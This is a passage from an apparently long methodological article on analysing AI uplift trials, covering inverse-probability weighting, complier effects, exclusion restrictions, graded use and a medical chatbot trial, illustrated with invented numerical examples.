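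Researchers then need to measure whatever affects both use and success, and adjust for it. One method is inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to users who resemble the people who did not use the model. Suppose the novices in the original invented trial took a skills test before assignment, and in each arm 40 scored high and 60 scored low. Without the model, high scorers succeed 40% of the time and low scorers never do. Using the model raises both success rates by 20 percentage points, and high scorers are more likely to use it.

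| In the arm with the model | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 |
| Users | 30 (75%) | 30 (50%) |
| Users who succeed | 18 | 6 |
| Weight for each user | 1/0.75 = 1.33 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Weighted number of users | 40 | 60 |
| Weighted successes | 24 | 12 |

After weighting, the users have the same mix of scores as the whole arm, and 36% of them succeed. Subtracting the internet-only arm's 16% gives a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 24 without weighting.

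The calculation assumes that users and non-users with the same test score would have done equally well, both with the model and without it. Suppose the 40 non-users would have gained only 5 points from the model, perhaps because they would have ignored its advice. The average effect if everyone used it would then be 60% of 20 plus 40% of 5, or 14 points. Weighting would still give 20, and no one could detect the error from the data.

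Long trials are harder because people start and stop using the model. Researchers estimate each participant's chance of following the protocol in each period, given her history, and multiply these chances together. If a participant had a 90% chance in the first week and a 50% chance in the second, her weight after two weeks would be 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2. People who stop following the protocol drop out of the calculation, and similar people who continue are given more weight to make up for them.

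Ordinary regression does not work well here, because whether a novice is stuck today affects whether she asks the model for help and also depends partly on the answer it gave her yesterday. Holding "being stuck" constant removes part of the model's benefit, since getting people unstuck is one of the ways it helps, but leaving it out ignores one reason novices use the model. Inverse-probability weighting is one of several methods, developed by Robins and others since 1986, that can handle this kind of feedback.

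### How well weighting works

The Coronary Drug Project is a useful test because taking a placebo reliably should not affect survival. In 1980, researchers adjusted for differences between the men but could not remove the gap in survival between those who took the placebo reliably and those who did not. Many people concluded that only intention-to-treat analyses were trustworthy. Murray and Hernán reanalysed data on the 2,787 men in the placebo arm, using 39 variables from the start of the trial and data from visits every four months. In their main analysis, the gap fell from 9.6 points to 1.5 after adjustment for the starting variables, and to 0.01 after weighting for the data from later visits.

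That is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −12 to 13 points, so it does not exclude the original gap of 10.9. A simpler analysis they published in 2016 is stronger evidence on this point. It reduced the gap to 2.5 points, with an interval from about −2 to 7.

Weighting can also fail. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions it needs to work. Researchers must measure all the shared causes of adherence and outcome, accurately and often enough, and model them correctly. Every kind of participant must also include some who kept to the protocol. If no low scorer in the invented trial had used the model, there would have been no low scorers to give extra weight to. Researchers can check for such gaps, but no statistical test can show that they have measured every relevant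 cause.

In Xuan and colleagues' simulations, weighting did better than an ordinary per-protocol analysis in most scenarios, even with imperfect choices of variables. The exception was an unusual case in which two causes of non-adherence biased the unweighted analysis in opposite directions and the biases cancelled out. This may be more common in uplift trials, where keenness can make using the model look more helpful than it is and being stuck can make it look less helpful. Researchers who measured and adjusted for only keenness could remove the upward bias but leave the downward one, and get a less accurate estimate than with no adjustment.

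### What uplift trials record

Uplift trials are good at recording use. Active Site kept chat logs and search histories and tracked how long participants actively used each application, which is more than many medical trials record about their participants' behaviour between visits. The researchers also measured prior experience with biology and AI, and nonverbal reasoning, which predicted success at growing cells in the internet-only arm.

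The reasons people use a model are harder to measure. A chat log may show that a novice was stuck, but only if she asked the model about it. Someone equally stuck who went to YouTube leaves no trace in the log, so being stuck appears correlated with use even if it isn't. Failed attempts and laboratory notebooks are better measures because they exist for everyone. The timing of surveys also matters. Active Site collected its baseline surveys at the fifth session, after some participants had gained access to the models. The delay matters little for prior biology experience, but a week with a model could change someone's confidence or interest in AI.

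*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI literacy and subject expertise before assignment, then logging queries, active time and revisions. These records would support a basic adjustment, but they would not show whether a participant distrusted AI, had lost interest in the task, or stopped querying the model because she no longer needed help.

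Even with perfect records, most uplift trials are too small for this method to give a precise answer. The Coronary Drug Project's placebo arm was many times larger than a typical uplift trial and still produced an interval about 25 points wide. A weighted estimate from a typical uplift trial is therefore best treated as exploratory.

Researchers planning a larger trial could improve the adjustment with little extra work by asking everyone in both arms, at the start of each session, how the task was going and what they planned to try next. They could also check the adjustment, as Murray and colleagues advise, against an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected, such as a second skills test taken before assignment and left out of the weights. If the weighted users still scored higher on that test than the internet-only arm by more than chance would explain, the weights would not have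 made the groups comparable.

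## The effect among people whom the offer turns into users

Weighting gives the right answer only if researchers have measured everything that affects both use and success. Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up avoids this requirement. In the invented trial, 12 points divided by 60% gives 20 points, the true effect of use among would-be users, and the researchers need no data on anyone's skill or motivation. But this method requires assumptions about how the offer works, and it gives the effect only for compliers, the people who use the model if offered it and not otherwise.

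### Types that assignment cannot change

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, sort participants into compliers, never-takers, always-takers and defiers by what each would do under either assignment. Usage logs show what a person did only under the assignment they received, so the logs narrow that person's type to two of the four.

| | Used a model | Did not use one |
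|---|---|---|
| Offered the model | Complier or always-taker | Never-taker or defier |
| Not offered it | Always-taker or defier | Complier or never-taker |

The principal strata in ICH's list of strategies extend this idea to other events after assignment. One stratum might be the people who would drop out of the internet-only arm but stay in the other arm. The lecture slides *Principal Stratification* trace the basic idea to Robins in 1986 and the term to Frangakis and Rubin in 2002. According to the slides, a person's stratum does not depend on the treatment she gets, and any comparison of treatments within a stratum is a causal effect.

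These properties make compliers a sounder group to study than users. A novice's arm affects whether she opens the model, but not whether she would open it if researchers offered it to her. Her type therefore acts like a trait measured before the trial, as *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on outcomes in medical trials, points out. Assignment is still random among people of the same type, so if researchers could see everyone's type, they could compare the compliers in one arm with the compliers in the other.

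### Deriving the ratio

They can get the same answer without seeing anyone's type, by turning the dilution formula around. If there are no defiers and the exclusion restriction holds, never-takers and always-takers succeed equally often in both arms. They cancel out when the researchers subtract one arm's success rate from the other's, which leaves the share of compliers times the effect of use on them. The difference in take-up equals that share, so dividing by it gives:

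effect of use among compliers = effect of the offer ÷ difference in take-up between the arms

Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved a general version of this result in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. They called the quantity "local" because it is an average only for people whose treatment the assignment changes. The proof holds even if use helps some people more than others.

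In the contaminated version of the invented trial, 10 points divided by 50% still gives 20 points. The ten people who found a model are now always-takers, so the estimate applies to 50 compliers per hundred people instead of 60.

Researchers often calculate the ratio with two-stage least squares, a regression method that predicts use from assignment and then relates the outcome to the predicted use. *Complier average treatment effects*, a university course page, compares the regression with direct division, using made-up data on a programme that encourages people to sleep under bed nets. The programme raised a health score by 5.99 points, and 61% of the people assigned to it used nets, compared with 19.5% of the others. Dividing 5.99 by the difference in net use, 0.415, gives 14.4 points, and the regression gives the same result.

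### The compliers' success rate without the model

A 20-point gain means something different for people who would otherwise succeed 20% of the time than for people who would otherwise succeed 70% of the time. Readers can also calculate this baseline success rate from the arm totals.

In the original invented trial, the 40 people who ignored the offer are never-takers, and four of them succeeded. The internet-only arm should contain about 40 similar people, of whom about four should succeed too. Since 16 people in that arm succeeded, about 12 of them were among its roughly 60 compliers, so the compliers' success rate without the model was about 20%.

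In the contaminated trial, the calculation has to remove always-takers as well as never-takers. Of the 90 non-users in the internet-only arm, 14 succeeded. Removing the 40 never-takers and their four successes leaves 10 successes among 50 compliers, or 20%. In the other arm, 24 of the 60 users succeeded, and ten of those users are always-takers. Four of the ten people who found a model on their own in the internet-only arm succeeded, so the same rate gives the always-takers four of the 24 successes. That leaves 20 successes among 50 compliers, or 40%.

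These rates also give the effect as a ratio. Use doubled the compliers' success rate, from 20% to 40%, while the offer multiplied the whole arm's rate by 1.75, from 16% to 28%. Dividing by the take-up works only for differences, so dividing 1.75 by the take-up of 60% would give 2.9, which does not measure any effect.

### A letter about flu vaccines

*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates the method with a medical trial that resembles one offering AI access. Researchers sent randomly chosen doctors letters encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu, then recorded which of 2,861 patients later went to hospital for flu-related reasons.

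A comparison of vaccinated with unvaccinated patients shows no benefit, since 8.5% of both groups went to hospital. That could be because doctors vaccinated the frailer patients. Among patients whose doctors got a letter, 30.8% had the vaccine and 7.8% went to hospital, compared with 18.9% and 9.3% among the rest. The letter therefore raised vaccination by about 12 percentage points and reduced the share of patients who went to hospital by about 1.5 points, so the estimated effect of vaccination among compliers is a reduction of about 12.5 points.

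This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 30 points to an increase of about 5, and would be wider if it accounted for researchers having assigned doctors rather than individual patients. Subtracting the other types, as in the invented trial, gives compliers an estimated hospitalization rate of 12.0% without the vaccine and −0.5% with it. A negative rate is impossible, so either chance distorted the figures or an assumption is false. Chance is enough to explain this small negative rate, but a large one in a large trial would be strong evidence against the assumptions.

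### Random assignment

Researchers directly control whether this assumption holds. At Active Site, an independent statistician assigned participants using random numbers from a public service, and staff could not see the list. The assumption can still fail in the analysis if results are missing for some participants.

Imbens stresses that any conclusion beyond the effect of the offer is only as credible as the additional assumptions behind it.

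### When the offer itself changes the outcome

Imbens calls the exclusion restriction the most critical of these assumptions and typically the most controversial. A doctor who receives a letter about flu might also tell patients to wash their hands, which would protect even those who never had the vaccine. Imbens and Angrist note that random assignment does not rule this out and that the assumption has no direct test, so researchers have to argue for it case by case.

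The offer could displace web searching in an uplift trial. Hong and colleagues found that participants with models made fewer internet searches than those without. If they searched less because they were asking a model instead, the lost searching is part of the effect of use, and the assumption holds. The assumption fails if a novice neglects her background reading because she plans to ask the model later, and then never does. If this cut the never-takers' success rate in the invented trial from 10% to 5%, the effect of the offer would fall to 10 points and the ratio to 16.7, although the model would help its users as much as before.

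The offer could also raise morale, or its absence could lower it. Participants at Active Site knew which arm they were in, and those in the internet-only arm became more convinced during the study that models would have helped them. But participants in both arms reported similar frustration and effort on a standard workload questionnaire, which is some evidence against a large difference in morale. However, these results are averages over all participants, while the assumption concerns the people whose use the offer did not change.

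The error grows as take-up falls:

error in the ratio = direct effect of the offer on never-takers × never-takers per complier

The planning workshop in the earlier example raised the never-takers' success rate by 5 points. With 40 never-takers for every 60 compliers, that would make the ratio 3.3 points too high. At 20% take-up, there would be 80 never-takers for every 20 compliers, and the error would be 20 points. Training both arms, as Active Site did, helps prevent this error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, also suggests training both groups, but to deal with differences in AI proficiency.

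Always-takers can cause a similar problem. Jones argues in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that, in some common situations, the exclusion restriction is likely to fail among people whose treatment the assignment does not change. In an uplift trial, someone who would have used a weak free model anyway may get a much better one if researchers offer it. The offer then helps her even though she counts as a user either way. If the ten people in the contaminated trial had found a model that raised their success rate by only 10 points, the effect of the offer would be 11 points and the ratio 22.

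The definition of use matters for the same reason. Suppose researchers count people as users only if they sent at least 50 messages. Someone who sent 20 useful messages is then a non-user whom the offer helped, and the ratio includes her gain in the effect for the heavier users. "Opened the model at least once" is a safer definition. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* shows that when use is a matter of degree, the ratio is a weighted average of the effects of successive units of use.

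### People who do the opposite

Imbens and Angrist call the assumption of no defiers "monotonicity". They find it plausible when patients decide for themselves whether to take a treatment. They give a counterexample in which two officials screen applicants for a social programme. Even if one official admits more people overall, the stricter one will probably admit some applicants whom the other would reject, and those applicants are defiers.

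If a firewall stops everyone in the internet-only arm from using a model, there are no defiers and no always-takers. Assuming this is less safe when people work at home. *Estimating Complier Average Causal Effects with Mixtures of Experts* (Grolleau, Beji and colleagues, 2024) notes that in online product tests, some users seek out the version they were not assigned.

Defiers don't bias the estimate if the model helps them as much as it helps compliers. Otherwise, as de Chaisemartin (2017) warns, the ratio is a weighted difference between the two groups' effects and can be very misleading. Suppose that of every 100 people in a trial, 60 are compliers, who gain 20 points from using the model, and 10 are defiers, who gain 50. The compliers add 12 points to the average effect of the offer and the defiers subtract 5, leaving 7. The offer raises take-up by 50 percentage points, so the ratio is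 14 points, even though both groups gain at least 20 from using the model. With enough defiers, the ratio could be zero or negative. *Counting Defiers* develops a way to estimate the number of defiers from the randomisation process, instead of assuming that there are none.

### Shared answers and hidden use

The ratio corrects for contamination only if researchers observe it. Suppose ten would-be users in the internet-only arm never open a model themselves but get its answers from friends in the other arm, and benefit as much as if they had used it. The effect of the offer is 10 points, as in the contaminated trial. But the logs record no use in the internet-only arm, so the researchers divide by 60% instead of 50% and get 16.7 points instead of 20. They would make the same mistake if ten people in that arm secretly used a chatbot and denied it in the exit survey.

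Missing records in the arm with the offer have the opposite effect. If the logs there captured only 50 of the 60 users in the original trial, the ratio would be 24 points.

Sharing within an arm also matters, because a never-taker who overhears a user's conversation benefits from the offer without using the AI herself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to how people influence one another, which a cluster trial can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that evaluators usually can't prevent every form of contamination and asks them to report what they did about it.

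### A real difference in take-up

If the offer does not change use, the divisor is zero. This is unlikely where researchers can block models in one arm, but it could easily happen in a trial of ordinary office workers. Suppose 90 of the 100 people offered a model use one, as do 80 of the 100 not offered it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 20. Dividing by such an uncertain number gives an unstable result and makes the usual formulas for confidence intervals unreliable. Economists call assignment a weak instrument in this case.

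### Who the compliers are

Researchers can describe the compliers as a group without being able to identify every one. In the version of the invented trial with a skills test, 30 of the 60 people who took up the offer scored high, compared with 10 of the 40 who ignored it. Nobody in the internet-only arm used a model, so the 60 who took up the offer are all compliers. Half of compliers are therefore high scorers, compared with a quarter of never-takers. EGAP recommends such comparisons to help judge whether the effect on compliers is likely to apply to everyone.

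This matters more when there are fewer compliers. EGAP mentions a study of how having children affects mothers' employment in which compliers were only 6% of the population. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* argues more broadly that effects within a principal stratum describe an unknown subset of people and may be of unclear use for decisions if that subset is small. This criticism partly applies to uplift trials, since the people a policy is about may not resemble the volunteers who opened the model.

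Researchers can use a placebo to identify the compliers in the comparison group. EGAP describes a study in which one group received automated phone calls encouraging them to vote and a placebo group received calls encouraging them to recycle, so the researchers could compare the people who answered in each group. In an uplift trial, the comparison group could get an assistant that looks the same as the real model but returns only ordinary search results. Comparing the people who opened each one would be fair if the same people would open either. In the invented trial, this would narrow the confidence interval from about 1–39 points to about 4–36 points. Participants would soon notice the difference between the tools, so the comparison should include everyone who opened their tool at first, whether or not they kept using it.

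### Wide intervals and null results

EGAP's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the complier effect is roughly the standard error of the offer's effect divided by the share of compliers. The interval in the contaminated trial is therefore wider for the effect of use (about −3 to 43 points) than for the effect of the offer (about −2 to 22 points). EGAP also calculates that, on cautious assumptions, a trial might need about 910 participants to detect an effect of use equal to a quarter of a standard deviation if 80% of people are compliers, and about 1,690 if 60% are. Both figures are far above the median of 110 participants in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners.

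Dividing the effect of the offer by take-up cannot turn a null result into a positive one. The ratio is zero whenever the effect of the offer is zero, so testing whether one is zero also tests the other. If a trial with 50% take-up finds that the offer had an effect of 2 points, with an interval from −8 to 12, the estimate for compliers is 4 points, with an interval from −16 to 24. Both intervals include zero.

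However, the upper end of the interval has doubled from 12 points to 24, so the data are compatible with a gain of 24 points among the people who used the model. Low take-up therefore makes a null result much less reassuring in a misuse trial, where the purpose may be to rule out a large effect.

### Bounds on the effect for everyone

The ratio doesn't measure the effect the model would have on never-takers if they used it. Robins, Manski, and Balke and Pearl responded to this problem by calculating bounds, the range of average effects that the data allow. Imbens contrasts their approach with his own work with Angrist, in which they gave up on estimating the average effect for everyone and settled for the average among compliers.

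In the original invented trial, never-takers succeed 10% of the time without the model. Their success rate with it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so using it could change their rate by −10 to +90 points. Combining this range with the compliers' 20-point effect gives an average effect of between 8 and 48 points if everyone used the model. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because it still would not show how never-takers would do with the model. In the contaminated trial the range is wider, from 0 to 50 points, because nobody knows how the always-takers would have done without a model.

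Extra assumptions narrow the range. If using the model never makes anyone do worse, the lower bound in the original trial rises to 12 points. If we also assume that never-takers would gain no more than compliers, the upper bound falls to 20 points. This second assumption might hold because people who expect to benefit are more likely to use the model.

Researchers can use the same approach when they doubt the exclusion restriction. If the offer might raise or lower everyone's success rate by up to 5 points, apart from any effect of use, the effect of use among compliers is between 11.7 and 28.3 points. Reporting this range would let readers judge how much the result depends on the assumption.

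### Predicting who would comply

Another option is to predict each person's type from data collected before assignment. In the invented trial with the skills test, 75% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers take up the offer. The internet-only arm should therefore contain about 30 compliers among its 40 high scorers and 30 among its 60 low scorers. Without the model, high scorers succeed 40% of the time and low scorers never do, so these 60 compliers would have 12 successes, a rate of 20%. Users in the other arm succeed 40% of the time, so the estimated effect is 20 points.

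This calculation relies on principal ignorability instead of the exclusion restriction. If a workshop had helped only the never-takers, the ratio would have risen to 23.3 points, but this estimate would have stayed at 20. Principal ignorability assumes that among people with the same measured characteristics, type is unrelated to how well they would do. If would-be users are keener than other people with the same test score, and keenness helps, the estimate is wrong. Weighting has essentially the same weakness.

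Grolleau and colleagues use this assumption in place of both the exclusion restriction and the assumption of no defiers. Their method first estimates each person's probability of being each type, then uses those probabilities to separate the outcomes of types that the logs don't distinguish. In their simulations, it had much lower error than the ratio when the ratio's assumptions failed, even if their statistical model was partly wrong. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) offer several estimators for effects within principal strata and a sensitivity analysis for their assumptions.

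This works better when use is easier to predict. Ottoboni and Poulos (2019), in *Estimating population average treatment effects from experiments with noncompliance*, predicted who, if given the chance, would enrol in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Their model correctly classified only about 70% of those who would enrol and 70% of those who would not. An uplift trial with a few baseline questions might do no better.

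### Carrying the effect to another population

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Generalizing causal effects with noncompliance*, address the case where researchers want to estimate the complier effect in a population that differs from their volunteers. Their example is a trial of long, non-judgmental conversations intended to reduce prejudice against unauthorised immigrants. Researchers wrote to 217,600 voters, but only 7,870 responded and entered the trial. The estimated effect was 8.8% for being assigned to a conversation and 13.2% among compliers. People who answer such a letter may be more willing to talk and easier to persuade than people who ignore it.

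The method reweights the trial's participants to resemble the target population, then recalculates the ratio. Suppose, in another version of the invented trial, that high scorers gain 30 points from use and low scorers gain 10, and that the share of high scorers is twice as large in the target population as in the trial.

| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up if offered the model | 75% | 50% |
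| Effect of the offer | 22.5 points | 5 points |
| Share of the trial | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the target population | 80% | 20% |

In the trial, the effect of the offer is 12 points and take-up is 60%, so the complier effect is 20 points. In the target population, the effect of the offer would be 19 points and take-up 70%, so the complier effect would be about 27 points. Both the effect of the offer and take-up have to be reweighted, because dividing the reweighted effect by the trial's take-up would give nearly 32 points.

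Chen and Huang assume that people with the same measured characteristics would be as likely to accept the offer, and would benefit as much from it, outside the trial as inside it. The exclusion restriction and the absence of defiers must hold in the target population too. Chen and Huang prefer these assumptions to principal ignorability, which Clark and colleagues used for the same problem in 2024, because people who refuse a conversation may also be harder to persuade. Similarly, novices who choose not to use a model might be less likely to follow its advice if they did use it.

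The methods differ in the data they need. Rudolph and van der Laan's (2017) method requires data on both assignment and take-up in the target population, while Chen and Huang's requires only background characteristics there. Ottoboni and Poulos use a separate survey of people who did or did not receive the treatment, and estimate the effect for those who received it. Even the least demanding method is difficult to apply to misuse, because nobody has a representative sample of would-be attackers whose skills and experience they could measure. Researchers could instead repeat the calculation for several imagined populations, such as trained biologists or beginners, if the trial included enough people of each kind.

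## Use as a matter of degree and skill

Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up requires researchers to sort every participant into users and non-users. Participants range from people who ask one question in several weeks to people who consult the model at every step. In the Active Site laboratory trial, participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, according to Hong and colleagues, but no particular number of prompts separates users from non-users.

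### Measures of use

The simplest measure is whether a participant sent any query at all. Researchers can also count messages, tokens, uploaded images, the share of tasks on which she consulted the model, or the share of its suggestions she followed. These measures can rank the same people differently, as with three invented novices:

| | Novice A | Novice B | Novice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 40 | 6 | 4 |
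| Tokens per day | 10,000 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Images uploaded per day | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of tasks with any use | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of suggestions followed | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If one query is enough to count as use, novices A, B and C are all users. Novice A, who sends many short questions and ignores most of the answers, is the heaviest user by messages. Novice B, who pastes in long documents, is the heaviest by tokens and images. Novice C, who asks a little about every task and does what the model suggests, is the heaviest by tasks covered and advice followed.

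Each measure has a weakness. Token counts include the model's words as well as the participant's, so people with a wordier model look like heavier users. The share of tasks gives an idle question the same weight as an hour of discussion, and it changes if researchers divide the work into tasks differently. Images are a useful measure in a laboratory, where a novice may not know how to describe what she sees, but a poor measure of help with writing or planning.

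The share of suggestions followed is the measure of use closest to the outcome, and it takes the most work to measure. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to record, among other things, whether the user followed the model's recommendation. Using this share to define use in the ratio is also risky, because someone can learn from an answer without following it. The share also partly reflects what users already know, since someone who knows the subject may follow good advice and reject bad advice.

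### The error from a strict cut-off

Suppose that in another invented trial, 30% of people use the model heavily if offered it, 30% use it lightly and 40% never open it. Nobody in the internet-only arm uses AI.

| | Share of each arm | Success without the offer | Success with the offer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30% | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| Light users | 30% | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
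| Never-takers | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Whole arm | 100% | 16% | 25% | 9 points |

Offering the model raises the average score by 9 points, because 30% of the people offered it gain 20 points and another 30% gain 10. If the researchers count everyone who opened the model as a user, they divide 9 by 60% and get 15 points, which is the true average gain among users. If they count only heavy users, they divide 9 by 30% and get 30 points, which is more than anyone in the trial gained.

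The error arises because the light users' gains stay in the 9 points after the light users have left the divisor:

ratio with a strict cut-off = average gain of heavy users + average gain of light users × light users per heavy user

Here that is 20 + 10 × 1. Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, warned political scientists that reducing a graded treatment to yes or no can substantially inflate estimates in this way. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) points out that the weights in the resulting sum of effects may not add up to one. In this example, the heavy users' gain and the light users' gain each have a weight of one, for a total of two.

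The strict cut-off also distorts the heavy users' estimated success rate without the model. Treating the light users as never-takers gives an estimate of 15%, when the true rate was 25%. In a more extreme case the estimate could be negative, and researchers might blame the random assignment when the only problem was their definition of use.

A loose cut-off distorts the estimate less than a strict one, which can produce a number that is not the average gain of any group. If 20 of the 40 never-takers had opened the model once and gained nothing, the ratio would be 9 divided by 80%, or about 11 points. That is the correct average gain for everyone who opened the model, although it includes people whose use was trivial.

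*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends estimating the complier effect, and in the same guideline it gives use of the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks as its example of compliance. Researchers who combined the two would divide the effect of access by the share of people above 80%, which would attribute the gains of everyone below that threshold to the people above it.

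The guideline also calls for tracking partial compliance continuously. With that data, researchers can avoid the error by dividing the effect of access by the share of people who used the tool at all, and separately reporting how many passed the 80% threshold. The framework is new, and its developers acknowledge that it has not yet been piloted or systematically reviewed by the community.

### The average causal response

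Another way to avoid the cut-off is to divide by the amount of use. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* calls the result the average causal response:

average causal response = effect of the offer ÷ difference in average use between the arms

If never-takers are scored 0, light users 1 and heavy users 2, average use is 0.9 in the arm with the model and zero in the other. The average causal response is therefore the 9-point effect of access divided by 0.9, or 10 points per level of use.

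This is a weighted average of the gain from each step up in use. Each step's weight is proportional to the number of people the offer moves across it. The offer moved all the light and heavy users across the first step, from no use to light use, but only the heavy users across the second, so the first step has a weight of two-thirds and the second one-third. Like the simpler ratio, this one assumes that the offer affects outcomes only through use and never reduces anyone's use.

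The 10 points are an average, so each extra level of use does not necessarily add 10 points. Heavy users might have gained all 20 of their points from the first level and none from the second, or the reverse. The average causal response would be 10 in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether limiting people to light use would reduce the uplift.

The unit in which use is measured also matters. Suppose light users send 50 messages each over the whole trial and heavy users send 500. Average use is then 165 messages per person offered the model, and the average causal response is about 5.5 points per 100 messages. About 82% of the weight falls on messages after the 50th, which only heavy users send. Applying this rate to individuals would predict a gain of 27 points for heavy users and less than 3 for light users, but the true gains are 20 and 10.

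Researchers can partly check the assumption that the offer never reduces use. If it holds, the share of people reaching any given level of use should be at least as high in the arm with the offer as in the control arm, apart from chance differences. Data from an office trial might fail this check if some staff replace a personal chatbot they used all day with an approved one they use once a week.

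### What heavy and light users gained

Economists disagree about which ratio to prefer. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* treats the yes-or-no version as a mistake because it is usually larger than the average effect per unit of use (the average causal response). Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators*, reply that the average causal response does not correspond to any clear policy. They defend the yes-or-no version only if the offer moves people from no use to some use, and not from some use to more.

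That condition holds automatically if nobody in the comparison group can use a model. "Any use" is therefore the better choice for a trial that effectively blocks models in its internet-only arm. The 15-point estimate then measures something people want to know, which is how much users gained on average from using the model as much as they did, compared with not using it.

Splitting the 15 points into separate gains for heavy and light users is harder. The researchers observe that heavy users succeed 45% of the time with the model and light users 25%. By removing the never-takers' results from those of the internet-only arm, they can calculate that the two groups together would have succeeded 20% of the time without the model. They cannot tell that this 20% is an average of 25% for heavy users and 15% for light users, because nothing in the internet-only arm shows who would have been a heavy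 user.

Rose and Shem-Tov show how to bound each group's gain. The two groups are equally large, so their success rates without the model must average 20%, and each must lie between 0% and 40%. Heavy users therefore gained between 5 and 45 points, and light users between −15 and 25. If the model made neither group worse on average, the ranges narrow to 5–30 points for heavy users and 0–25 for light users. Even then, light users could have gained five times as much as heavy users.

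Rose and Shem-Tov applied their method to an Oregon experiment that gave randomly chosen low-income people the chance to enrol in Medicaid. The people who stayed enrolled longest used the most healthcare and reported the worst health. In an uplift trial, heavy users of a model may likewise be the novices whose work is going worst.

### Amount and skill

Two novices can have the same message count in a log and get very different help. One describes what she has tried and asks what could have gone wrong, while the other asks "is this right?" and accepts the answer.

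In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. Access to the model raised average performance, but the gains were very uneven. Skill in getting useful output from the model, filtering it and checking it, which Anand calls AI Interaction Competence, predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Results varied less when participants also received conceptual maps to guide their work.

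In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of data science students, technical experience was the strongest predictor of success. This need not conflict with the earlier finding, because experienced students would also do better without the model, so experience can predict who does well without predicting who gains most from it. Experience may also help students use the model. In the study's logs, experienced students gave it clearer context and split problems into parts, while novices tended to turn to it when they ran into trouble.

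People also learn some parts of using a model faster than others. In the same study, demonstrations and extra time led students to write clearer prompts, but the students still found it hard to evaluate the answers. A short course could therefore improve the questions people ask without helping them spot wrong answers.

Dividing the effect of access by take-up doesn't correct for unskilled use. The resulting complier effect is the effect of using the model with the skill compliers had. To learn how skill changes the effect, researchers have to measure every participant's skill before assignment. A skill score based on conversations during the trial exists only for people who had the model, and it may be high partly because the task was going well.

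### A trial in which everyone used the model

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues shows how large the loss can be when everyone given the model uses it. The University of Oxford led the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Participants each worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios between August and October 2024, until each of the four groups had produced 600 responses. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

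The trial required everyone in the chatbot groups to use the chatbot, so take-up was 100%. Dividing the effect of the offer by take-up leaves it unchanged, so it equals the effect of "any use". That effect was not positive. People in the comparison group, most of whom used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which is roughly the difference between one person in three and just under one in two. They chose the right course of action about as often as chatbot users did, and only 43% of choices across all four groups were right.

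Non-use cannot explain why people did so much worse than the same chatbots working alone, and counting messages would miss much of what went wrong. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, one because it "seemed pretty confident". Another held back information and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions, which was sensible but might look like poor use in a log.

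People who know the subject do not necessarily get the full benefit of AI access. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors prompted badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

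Bean and colleagues also could not reproduce the loss with simulated users. They had one model play the patient and consult another. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people, and their scores on individual scenarios did not predict people's. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

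The published results exclude some people who were assigned a chatbot. A technical fault stopped two of the chatbots from answering, and the researchers replaced the 98 people affected. If the fault occurred at random, replacing them causes no bias, but the results then show the effect of a working chatbot. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept those 98 people, because outages are part of having access to a chatbot in practice. Another 101 people dropped out after assignment, in similar numbers from each group.

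### Designs that measure or change use

Logging is the least intrusive option. It doesn't change the offer of AI access, so researchers can still estimate the intention-to-treat effect, and they can describe use by any measure they like. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings, and asks researchers to confirm that the group with AI used it and the comparison group did not. It also asks them to list non-adoption in advance as a way the trial could fail, and to say how they would detect it. But people who know they are being watched may behave differently, and in a misuse trial they may avoid the questions the trial is about. Logs also allow many definitions of use, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

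Training everyone before assigning them to groups, as Active Site did, reduces the number of novices who fail because they have never used a chatbot. But without an untrained group, the trial cannot measure the effect of the training or show how untrained people would perform. Training may also make the comparison group more eager to find a model of their own.

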